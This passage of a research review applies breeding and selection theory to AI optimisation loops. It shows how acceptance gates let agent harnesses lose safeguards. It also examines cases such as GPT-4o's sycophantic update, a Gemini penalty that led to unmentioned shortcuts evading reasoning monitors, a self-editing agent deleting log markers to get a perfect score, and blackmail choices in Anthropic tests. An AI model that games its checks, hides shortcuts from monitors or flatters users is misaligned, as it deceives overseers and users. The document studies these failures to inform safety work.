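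The forecast for the selection differential is spread times agreement. Spread is the SD of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. If riskiness has an SD of 0.3 among the answers and a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's preferences, the kept answers should be about 0.15 riskier than the average answer. The full formula also includes a factor for how strongly the judge selects, but for the top two of six answers from a normal distribution that factor is 0.95, so leaving it out changes little.

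The simplest rule for the response predicts that the model's next value will equal the average value of the kept answers, which amounts to a heritability of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, this rule had an average error of 0.081 per round, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Forecasts of the final value from first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

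These forecasts are good, but they cover only short loops, two values, and models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the remaining error arose because agreement changed as training altered the answers the judge saw. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, these changes sent some runs up and others down.

The covariance-with-passing identity also holds in reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded answers more likely. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) replaced the pass mark with each answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers.

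When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Agreement with the user was not part of the reward, but copying the suggestion often earned it. Adding up the covariances over training reproduced the average change in this trait to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means always following the wrong suggestion. The calculation can't forecast the next change, because it needs the updated model's probabilities.

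Selection also has no lasting effect if later proposals don't retain what it kept. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), language models proposed equations to fit scientific data, and later proposals built on the best earlier ones. Useful terms carried over only weakly from one generation to the next, and the loop solved no more problems than independent proposals did. A harness loop avoids this loss when it keeps the accepted edit instead of asking a model to reproduce it.

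### Noise across several thresholds

A threshold on a noisy score sometimes rejects a change that is good enough. Suppose an edit exactly meets all five of a gate's standards, and each test wrongly rejects such an edit 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the edit passes all five tests with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the gate wrongly rejects it about 23% of the time. That rate can never exceed 25%, and it can fall as low as 5% if all five scores come from the same run and the errors coincide.

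To bring false rejections back to 5%, the designer must let each test wrongly reject only about 1% of such edits, which means lowering each threshold by about 0.67 standard errors. One standard error is the SD of the luck in a score. But lower thresholds let more bad edits through. If an edit meets four standards and falls 3 standard errors short on the fifth, the original gate accepts it 7% of the time and the loosened gate 24%. If every test has twice as many items, the loosened gate accepts that edit less than 3% of the time and still wrongly rejects only 5% of good edits.

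Repeated attempts also make a bad edit more likely to pass the gate. If the loop proposes the same bad edit ten times and each test uses fresh items, the original gate has about a 52% chance of accepting it at least once.

Adding thresholds makes each accepted candidate's scores more trustworthy but increases the total inflation from luck, known as the winner's curse. With a heritability of 0.5 and 5% of candidates accepted overall, luck inflates an accepted candidate's score by an average of 1.03 SD when there is one test. With five unrelated tests, it inflates each score by an average of 0.36 SD, for a total of 1.8 SD.

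Gates that require no measured loss on any test are much stricter. An edit that improves coding and leaves four other qualities unchanged will score below the incumbent on each of those four about half the time, ignoring ties. If the measurement errors are independent, the edit passes all four tests about one time in 16. A designer can allow for noise by accepting small losses, but if each edit may lose 5 points relative to the incumbent, ten accepted edits can lose 50 in total.

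Hamm and Zhang avoid this by comparing each category of task with its level at the start of the run. In simulations where gains in some categories strongly tended to harm others, at least one category fell by more than 20 points in 20 to 58% of runs when the floor moved with the incumbent, but in less than 1% of runs when the floor was fixed at the starting level.

They also tested the fixed floor in a loop where a small Qwen model edited one prompt for six kinds of puzzle. To be accepted, an edit had to raise the average score by two standard errors and keep every category within 5 points of its starting score. The average rose by 37 points, compared with 44 under greedy acceptance. In 7 of the 15 greedy runs, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting score, though it always recovered by the end. This happened in none of the 15 runs with the fixed floor.

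The floor did so little harm partly because it became easier to clear as the prompt improved. With 100 items per category and scores near 40%, an edit that improved one category and left the other five at their starting level would fail at least one floor about 74% of the time. Such failures would be rare once the other categories had risen well above their starting levels.

These runs used much smaller margins than Hamm and Zhang's mathematical guarantees require. With 100 items per category, an edit must raise the average score by 19 points to qualify. Gates with that margin accepted one edit in 18,000 simulated runs.

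## AI experiments on safeguards lost behind passing scores

A system can make a gain that holds up on new tasks and still lose something that no test measures. In *Masked Erosion*, Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long tested whether margin can be lost this way. They gave AI agents several overlapping safeguards, ran loops that proposed deleting them, and recorded which deletions each acceptance gate let through. Their study is the closest AI counterpart to the breeding experiments on unselected traits.

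### One safeguard behind another

One set of loops used AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and user accounts. The agent's notes hold logins for several apps. In some tasks, which act as traps, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working login. The agent never needs that login, and an automatic check records harm if it acts in the other user's account. Four written safeguards protect against this:

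- Every note names the user it belongs to.
- The agent may use a login from its notes only if it matches its own user's login.
- After logging in, the agent checks whose account it has entered.
- A general rule forbids acting for anyone else.

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They call a harness protected if no more than 5% of trap tasks end in harm. A harness's margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would push harm above 5%. The table shows some results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent.

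| Safeguards left | Trap tasks ending in harm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| Owner names and login matching | 0% | 2 |
| Owner names only | 0% | 1 |
| Login matching only | 0.8% | 1 |
| General rule only | 16.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

Either owner names or login matching alone is enough to keep harm close to zero. When an edit deletes one while the other still works, So and colleagues call the deletion masked. A harness with only owner names causes no more harm than one with all four safeguards, but losing owner names too would leave it with none.

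Testing for harm rarely reveals a masked deletion. A deletion counts as masked only if the edited harness still causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, so a batch with four trap tasks would show new harm at most 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The masked deletions actually caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, which a batch with four would reveal about 6% of the time. Deletions that left the harness unprotected caused new harm in 42% of trap tasks.

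The other loops used OpsSim, a simulated computer service in which the agent clears out old entries. In its trap tasks, following a shortcut suggested in the notes would also delete an entry still in use. One of the four safeguards is an instruction to ask the entry's owner first, and it is the only one that is enough on its own for DeepSeek. Limiting the agent's steps let So and colleagues vary how much the safeguards interfered with ordinary tasks. With three steps, DeepSeek solved 30% of these tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. With four steps, the safeguards did not reduce the share it solved.

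### The loops and their gates

The experiment had 411 loops, most of them eight rounds long, under ten gate rules. In 393 loops, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard each round. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Each round usually compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of which were traps.

Five of the gates matter most here:

- The greedy gate accepts an edit if the new version solves more tasks.
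- The paired gate accepts an edit only if the McNemar test finds the gain significant at the 5% level.
- The harm veto applies the greedy rule and also rejects any edit that causes new harm on the batch's trap tasks.
- The harm audit applies the greedy rule, then runs the new version 120 times on trap tasks. It rejects the edit if harm exceeds 5% or if any of it is new.
- The removal test applies the greedy rule, then checks that the harness stays protected when each remaining safeguard is removed in turn.

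The harm veto, the harm audit and the removal test are all conjunctive gates.

### Drift and selection

So and colleagues borrow the distinction between drift and selection from population genetics and apply it to deletions. Let g be the true gain in the share of tasks solved, n the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the SD of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The strength of the evidence for a gain is then

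z = g√n/σ

The greedy gate accepts the deletion with probability about Φ(z), and the paired gate with probability about Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

If a deletion has no effect on success, z is 0. Drift then carries it through the greedy gate up to half the time and through the paired gate at most 5% of the time, whatever the batch size. If the deletion helps the agent solve more tasks, z grows with the batch size, and selection increasingly determines whether the deletion is accepted. The table shows the formula's results for a true gain of 10 percentage points and a σ of 0.4.

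| Tasks in the batch | Accepted by the greedy gate | Accepted by the paired gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 30% |
| 40 | 94% | 47% |
| 120 | over 99% | 86% |

With DeepSeek in AppWorld, every deletion was close to neutral (z between −1.1 and 1.1). The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired gate accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while all six paired loops stayed protected. The final versions from the greedy loops solved 35.8% of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original harness, so the gains that led the greedy gate to accept the deletions were inflated by luck.

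Drift can reduce margin even if margin does not covary with the test score. Every proposal in these loops removed a safeguard, so proposals had less margin on average than the incumbent, and a gate that accepts some of them by chance reduces margin on average. If some proposals had added safeguards, the same gate would have accepted some of those by chance too.

The paired gate slows drift but doesn't stop it. If its acceptance rates stayed constant, a loop would have a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200. The paired gate also rejects many useful edits. When So and colleagues tested an edit that really improved success by 7.5 points, the paired gate accepted it 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

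Selection is harder to prevent because the gain is real. In three-step OpsSim, an agent that doesn't have to ask the owner can spend that step on the task instead. For three of the models, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was sufficient by itself. The paired gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it, and 13 of the 18 paired loops with these models ended unprotected. Across all recorded decisions, the paired gate accepted 3% of deletions with z below 1.645 and 50% of those above it.

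In breeding terms, margin and performance have a negative covariance here, so selecting for performance reduces margin as a correlated response. A stricter test of whether the performance gain is real can't prevent that loss.

### Larger batches and cheaper deletions

So and colleagues then varied how much a single safeguard lowered performance on ordinary tasks. They went back to four-step OpsSim and made the owner fail to reply on a fixed share of tasks, so an agent that waited for an answer failed those tasks. The table shows how many of six paired loops ended unprotected, along with the drop in the share of ordinary tasks solved when all the safeguards are in place. A dash means So and colleagues ran no loops with that combination.

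| Cost of the safeguards (points) | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 of 6 | – |
| 3 | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| 32 | – | 4 of 6 | – |

When protection lowered scores by 15 points, all the harnesses in loops with 20-task batches kept it, and all six in loops with 40-task batches lost it. Before running the loops, So and colleagues had finalized a simulation, which predicted that half of the loops would lose protection at a reduction of 20 points with 20-task batches, 9 points with 40-task batches and 3 points with 120-task batches.

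The results for 120 tasks are less certain, because those batches repeated tasks and contained only about 50 different ordinary ones. If the gate had counted each task once, it would have rejected 4 of the 10 deletions it accepted. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

More testing can worsen the loss of safeguards because it raises heritability. If deleting a safeguard really improves performance, a more accurate test detects the improvement more often, so the loop loses margin faster. Developers still need large test sets to know whether gains are real.

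### What a harm audit leaves behind

The table compares the gates in AppWorld, with six loops per gate. The original harness had a margin of 2 and solved 40% of ordinary tasks. The last column shows how often the final versions caused harm on trap tasks when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used them.

| Gate | Loops ending unprotected | Average final margin | Ordinary tasks solved | Harm under the weaker model |
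|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
| Harm veto, about 4 trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 41% | 40% |
| Harm audit, 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
| Removal test | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

With the 120-run audit, all six loops stayed protected, but five ended with a margin of 1. The margin shrank much as it did above the fixed safety floor in the invented loop.

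In a version of OpsSim where each kind of trap had only one safeguard, every deletion exposed the agent to harm, and the audit rejected all 23 deletions that passed the greedy rule. The harm veto lost five of six loops in the same setting, because a batch with four trap tasks often didn't include the kind of trap that the deleted safeguard protected against. A larger audit can therefore catch rare harm, but it can't detect the loss of a backup that isn't yet needed.

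The backup safeguards mattered more when the model changed. One loop under the harm veto accepted three deletions, which left login matching as the only safeguard. Its final version caused harm in 2.5% of trap runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, while the original harness caused none with either model.

Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner names. It caused harm in 2 of 200 runs with versions that kept the names and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the names alone, and in 89 of 200 without them. Owner names and login matching were interchangeable for DeepSeek, so nothing in the loop favored keeping the names, which mattered more for Qwen3-30B.

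This effect was large only for weaker models. Qwen3-30B solved about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and ran out of steps in most runs. So and colleagues also tried two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on versions that were still protected under DeepSeek. With these models, versions from the greedy, harm-veto and similar loops caused harm only 2.5 percentage points more often than versions from the paired loops. The results are therefore most relevant to an operator who moves a tuned harness to a cheaper model without retesting it.

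### Edits written by a language model

In the 18 loops with free rewriting, the proposing model had instructions to make the harness cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a safeguard but often weakened one. For example, it changed the check after login so that the agent ran it only when unsure whose login it had used. An agent that has mistaken someone else's login for its own user's would skip the check. When this check was the only safeguard, the new wording allowed harm in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% for the original.

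These loops accepted ten edits to safety text, which raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 16.3). Seven of the ten relaxed a check. Weakening safeguards can therefore produce real performance gains, even when nobody deliberately introduces the deletions.

So and colleagues also ran the prompt optimizer GEPA three times, scoring only task success. All three final versions kept the safety rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still caused no harm, because it followed the safety rules. Qwen3-30B caused harm in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 for the original.

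Three GEPA runs with so few harmful cases can't establish how often this happens, but they do show a weakness in checking edits by reading the safety rules. An AI judge marked every safeguard in the two harmful versions as intact. It also flagged 17 of GEPA's rewrites of the rules as weaker, although 13 of them had replaced a check with a stricter one.

### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to freeze the safety text by having the loop restore it before testing each edit. In four of the free-rewriting loops, So and colleagues did this. The final versions solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in those loops. They caused harm in none of the runs with DeepSeek and in 1.9% of the runs with Qwen3-30B.

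In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected, though they could still delete the other safeguards. Their final versions solved 94.6% of ordinary tasks, about 5 percentage points less than the final versions under the greedy gate.

Freezing part of a system removes the variation that selection would act on, so it protects only what the developer has identified. In one modification loop, the safety text was frozen, but the loop added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks. The code that measures safety also needs protection. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), an agent that edits its own code got a perfect score for avoiding invented tool calls by removing the log markers that the scoring code relied on.

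The other remedy is the removal test, which makes margin a measured trait. It needs 30 runs for each safeguard it removes, and in AppWorld it used about as much computing as the 120-run audit. All six AppWorld loops stayed protected, and their success was no lower than that of the greedy loops. Margin still fell from 2 to an average of 1.33, partly because 30 runs give a noisy result. A version with a true harm rate of 10% has an 18% chance of passing, which requires at most one harmful run in 30.

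Keeping backup safeguards lowers ordinary performance much more when the safeguards use up steps. In three-step OpsSim, the removal test again kept all six loops protected, but they solved only 64.6% of ordinary tasks, 35 percentage points less than under the greedy gate. The test also failed to detect changes in wording, and the proposing model weakened the login-matching rule in all three free-rewriting loops that used the test.

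### How far these results apply

Most of the loops tested only deletions that were planted, so they show how gates respond to pressure on safeguards but not how often real optimizers create that pressure. The experiments also covered only two environments, each with one kind of harm and four safeguards.

Some safeguards make no difference to a strong model. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek still asked customers to confirm all 136 changes to their records after So and colleagues deleted the rule requiring it. Losing such a rule has no effect until a model that needs the rule uses the same harness.

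So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before the relevant tests; 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Seven of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. Among the other seven, three effects were smaller than predicted, two were larger, and two gates that check for harm gave less protection than expected. The directions of the main effects are therefore better supported than their sizes. The researchers arrived at the drift explanation only after the AppWorld tests did not show the selection they had predicted there.

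### Security checks removed from code

Computer programs can lose safeguards in the same way when AI models revise them repeatedly. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise short programs for ten rounds, with requests such as adding features or improving speed. Some of these revision loops rejected any change in which a security scanner found a new vulnerability. An AI reviewer that had no part in accepting or rejecting changes compared the first and last versions to look for weakened defences that the scanner can't recognise.

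| Gate | Runs with more serious vulnerabilities found by the scanner | Runs with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Functional tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system, which also checks named safeguards | 0% | 2.1% |

In one case, a model asked to simplify a program deleted the function that checks user input. The scanner reported nothing because a second defence against the same attack remained in the code, which makes this a masked deletion. A gate that combined tests with the scanner did no better against hidden weaknesses than having no gate.

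Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to make riskier changes, but their data don't establish this. If each condition had 96 runs, hidden weaknesses appeared in 12 runs with no gate and 20 with the scanner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fall to about 2 with the full system is harder to explain by luck. That system lists functions and patterns that protect the program and rejects changes that remove them. It also limits the size of each change and helps the model learn from its rejected attempts, so the check on listed safeguards may not account for the whole improvement.

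*DoppelVet* (2026) addresses a related problem in which updates get the same results on the usual checks but differ in safety. It compares versions before accepting an update instead of judging each version alone. In a ten-generation loop, safety got worse at some point in 0.4% of runs with this method, compared with 30.4% without it.

### Useful updates that cause later failures

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons learned on one task cause harm on another. A personal assistant agent worked on everyday tasks for a fictional user and got feedback on whether it had completed them. It could then update its instructions, memory procedures or tools. After several tasks, the researchers stopped the updates and gave safety tests to both this agent and a copy that had never updated itself. Every test could be completed without breaking the safety rules.

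Across 48 task sequences and three models, agents completed 35.7% of the test tasks without updates and 47.2% with them. The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the agents without updates failed none. But this comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues rewrote each test up to five times, looking for versions that the updated agent would fail and the agent without updates would pass.

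In a fairer comparison that includes every version tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the others 833 times (24%). These tests are still not a random sample, because the search targeted failures in the updated agents. The results show that useful updates can cause later harm, but don't give a reliable estimate of how often.

The failures are consistent with one change affecting two traits. In one case, an agent changed a tool from hiding sensitive details automatically to hiding them only on request. Updates to tools and skills led to failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for updates to instructions and 37% for updates to memory.

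Tool failures were also harder to catch. A monitor that read one model's reasoning prevented 71% of its harmful outputs overall, but only 55% of those due to tools. In those cases, the harm may come from the tool's code without appearing in the reasoning.

Das and colleagues did not compare acceptance gates, so their experiment can't show whether a stricter gate would have rejected the harmful updates. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) also measured safety without a gate to protect it. In models from three families, refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-improvement. The experiment had no control loop that accepted updates at random, so it isn't clear how much of this fall is due to selection.

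### When performance and security improve together

Performance and safety can improve together. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for coding agents. They scored functionality by whether the code passed its tests and security by whether it blocked a known attack. In one run that selected for both, functionality rose from 56.7% to 70.0% and security from 56.7% to 76.7%. The same harness had the best score on both, so at that point there was no trade-off between them.

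Selecting on functionality alone had little effect on security, and the direction varied. On the 30 tasks used for the search, security rose from 56.7% to 60.0%, a difference of one task. It fell from 46.7% to 43.3% on tasks with unfamiliar types of vulnerability, and from 46.4% to 39.3% on another benchmark. These results suggest that the covariance between functionality and security is close to zero, not that better performance generally reduces security.

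The starting point may explain why Yu and colleagues' results differ from those in OpsSim. They began with a deliberately basic harness, which left room for changes that helped with both goals, such as building the program and checking the result. In three-step OpsSim, a safeguard and the task competed for the same few steps. The formula for animals that divide their energy between production and defence predicts this pattern.

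Yu and colleagues also compared ways of accepting changes, with the rest of their system unchanged. One rule set a hard threshold and another ranked versions by a weighted sum. Their own rule takes a version's shortfall from the best score so far on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and accepts a change that reduces the larger result. If the best score is 80 on both goals and the current version scores 70 for functionality and 60 for security, equal weights make security the larger shortfall, so only a change that improves security can be accepted. The loop keeps several versions with different weights.

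| Acceptance rule | Functionality | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Hard threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Largest shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% |

The hard threshold barely improved security. Yu and colleagues explain that the threshold treats all versions above it as equally good, so selection for security stops once a version passes. Breeding theory predicts this result and also the advantage of the weighted sum, which is a selection index.

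The scores in the table come from the 30 tasks used in the search, so each task is worth 3.3 points. On new tasks with unfamiliar vulnerabilities, the security gain from the largest-shortfall rule was 20.0 points, down from 36.6.

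## Cases from deployed and frontier models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published an account of a change that did well on one measure and badly on another. These cases come from the companies' own training work, not from tests of acceptance gates, so each bears on only some of the predictions from breeding.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

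The update had already gone through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model feels to work with | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | Did not block the release |
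| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's release process was only partly a conjunctive gate, because safety evaluations could block a release but staff weighed the other results against each other. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no deployment evaluation tracked it, and testers were not explicitly asked to look for it. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

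In breeding terms, sycophancy was an unmeasured trait that probably covaried positively with user approval, which was measured. The update's training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the later user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so more agreeable answers could do well on both. Stricter safety thresholds would probably not have helped, because the safety tests mostly concerned malicious users.

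OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and each of three new signals adds 0.4 points. Adding any one new signal leaves a net penalty of 0.6 points, but adding all three produces a net reward of 0.2, so training starts to increase flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal. OpenAI did test the combined model, but none of its tests measured sycophancy.

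The case does not show that the release checks selected for sycophancy, because training had already produced the sycophantic model and the checks may only have let it through. To tell which happened, OpenAI would need to compare the versions it accepted with the ones it rejected.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

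A sycophancy evaluation protects only against sycophancy. Testers and volunteers can notice problems nobody has listed, but they also raise false alarms. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, about seven in ten of the updates they flag will be fine. OpenAI's account describes one case where the unease was justified, but one case doesn't show how often it is.

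### A shortcut penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts. While developing Gemini 4, Google found that a training penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly reached this written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

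- Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Much of the 61% fall appears to have been a change in wording rather than a drop in the number of shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because it combines different measures.

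Google also had a partial control, a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence on whether the penalty also made the model take more shortcuts, since that would require comparing the number of shortcuts taken in the two runs.

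The penalty was part of training, not an acceptance gate. Training makes well-rewarded answers more common in what the model produces next. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average because it often fails, while a shortcut always passes and earns 1 point, minus 0.8 if the reasoning mentions it. If each update changes the frequency of every kind of answer in proportion to its reward, the mix develops as follows.

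| | Honest attempts | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| After 1 update | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| After 2 updates | 60% | 9% | 31% |
| After 3 updates | 42% | 3% | 55% |

After one update, shortcuts fall from 40% of answers to 33%, and the penalty appears to work. After three updates, shortcuts make up 58% of answers, and nearly all of them are silent.

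An acceptance gate selects among finished versions of a system. If it rejected versions that often mention shortcuts, it would favour silence about shortcuts only if some proposed versions already mentioned them less often than others. It is also applied once per version, whereas training can compare many thousands of answers. A training penalty is only one term in the total reward, so success on the task can offset it, as in a selection index. The Gemini case therefore shows the direction of selection when the penalty falls on the evidence of a shortcut, but not how fast a gate would have the same effect.

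The mistake could still weaken a later gate. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI experiment found the same pattern, according to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. When training rewarded shortcuts but punished the model for reasoning about them openly, the model learned to take them in ways its monitors missed. Results from two companies thus support the direction of the effect.

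### Two ways to pass Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic's experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of improving the same test score. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI refused to do harm. They then improved these examples by having the AI explain its ethical reasoning. In a different set of training data, the users rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemmas. They asked for advice, and the AI gave thoughtful answers that followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

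| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI refuses | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI refuses and explains its values | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of these audits, despite having seen far less data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had also trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

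A gate that allowed harmful choices in at most 5% of the tests would accept both the model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas and the one trained on advice. The effect on untested behaviour then depends on which kind of change the loop proposes. Suppose half the proposals do nothing and the other half reduce harmful choices in the tests by 20 points, so the gate accepts only the second half. If all the useful proposals train on similar dilemmas, the audit results stay the same. If they all train on advice, and each reduces misbehaviour in the audits by 10 points, the accepted versions also improve by 10 points in the audits. The gate and the test scores are the same in both cases, but the covariance between test and audit behaviour is zero in the first and positive in the second. Breeders see the same thing when two gene variants both add muscle but only one makes calving harder.

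The experiments give less support to the simpler claim that broad training always carries over better than narrow training. The advice data worked well only after Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues think the explanations matter more than the actions, but acknowledge they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

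In other experiments too, the side effects of a change depended on how developers made it and which model they started from. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours that a Gemini model had picked up from example answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the model's tendency to blackmail or its confusion about dates, but having a different model answer the same prompts removed both.

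Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The covariance can therefore change with the incumbent, even if the proposed edit stays the same.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result and also found that the starting model mattered. Rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved one open model on a range of alignment tests outside its training. Other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve.

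Training that carries over well can also have unwanted side effects. Researchers at Google DeepMind used similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash, and the model behaved better in situations unlike its training. But an early version was trained on too many examples of an AI asking for clarification, so it did so even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, and the researchers saw the problem only when they looked at the whole set. The model also copied habits of phrasing from its training data, and these did not always affect its evaluation scores.

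Selecting directly on tests can also improve results on tests that weren't used for selection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving general ability. Across ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the strongest methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark and in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one used in the search. The search resembles a loop with several tests more closely than the Claude experiments do, and the covariance with the untested results was positive. But the extra tests measured the same kinds of failure, so they are weaker evidence about unrelated traits.

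### Missing controls and selective reporting

Published cases are a poor guide to how often gates fail. Millions of people used GPT-4o, so OpenAI had to explain why its behaviour had changed. A company has much less reason to write about an update that improved an untested trait. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accepted updates make an untested trait noticeably worse and 60 make one better. If companies describe half the failures and 5% of the improvements, the public will read about ten failures and three improvements, although improvements were three times as common.

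OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if the April update was one of them and the other four had no hidden problems, one failure in five would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 72%.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers change the training data, rewards and tests between generations of models, so the improvement doesn't show whether stricter gates helped.

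None of the three cases has an equivalent of the unselected control line in a breeding experiment. Kutasov and colleagues trained the same model on different data, so they still have good evidence that the data caused the differences. Google's comparison run isolates the effect of the penalty on what the model wrote, though a single pair of runs could also differ by chance. OpenAI could compare the update only with the version it replaced, which shows that the update increased sycophancy but not which parts of it were responsible.

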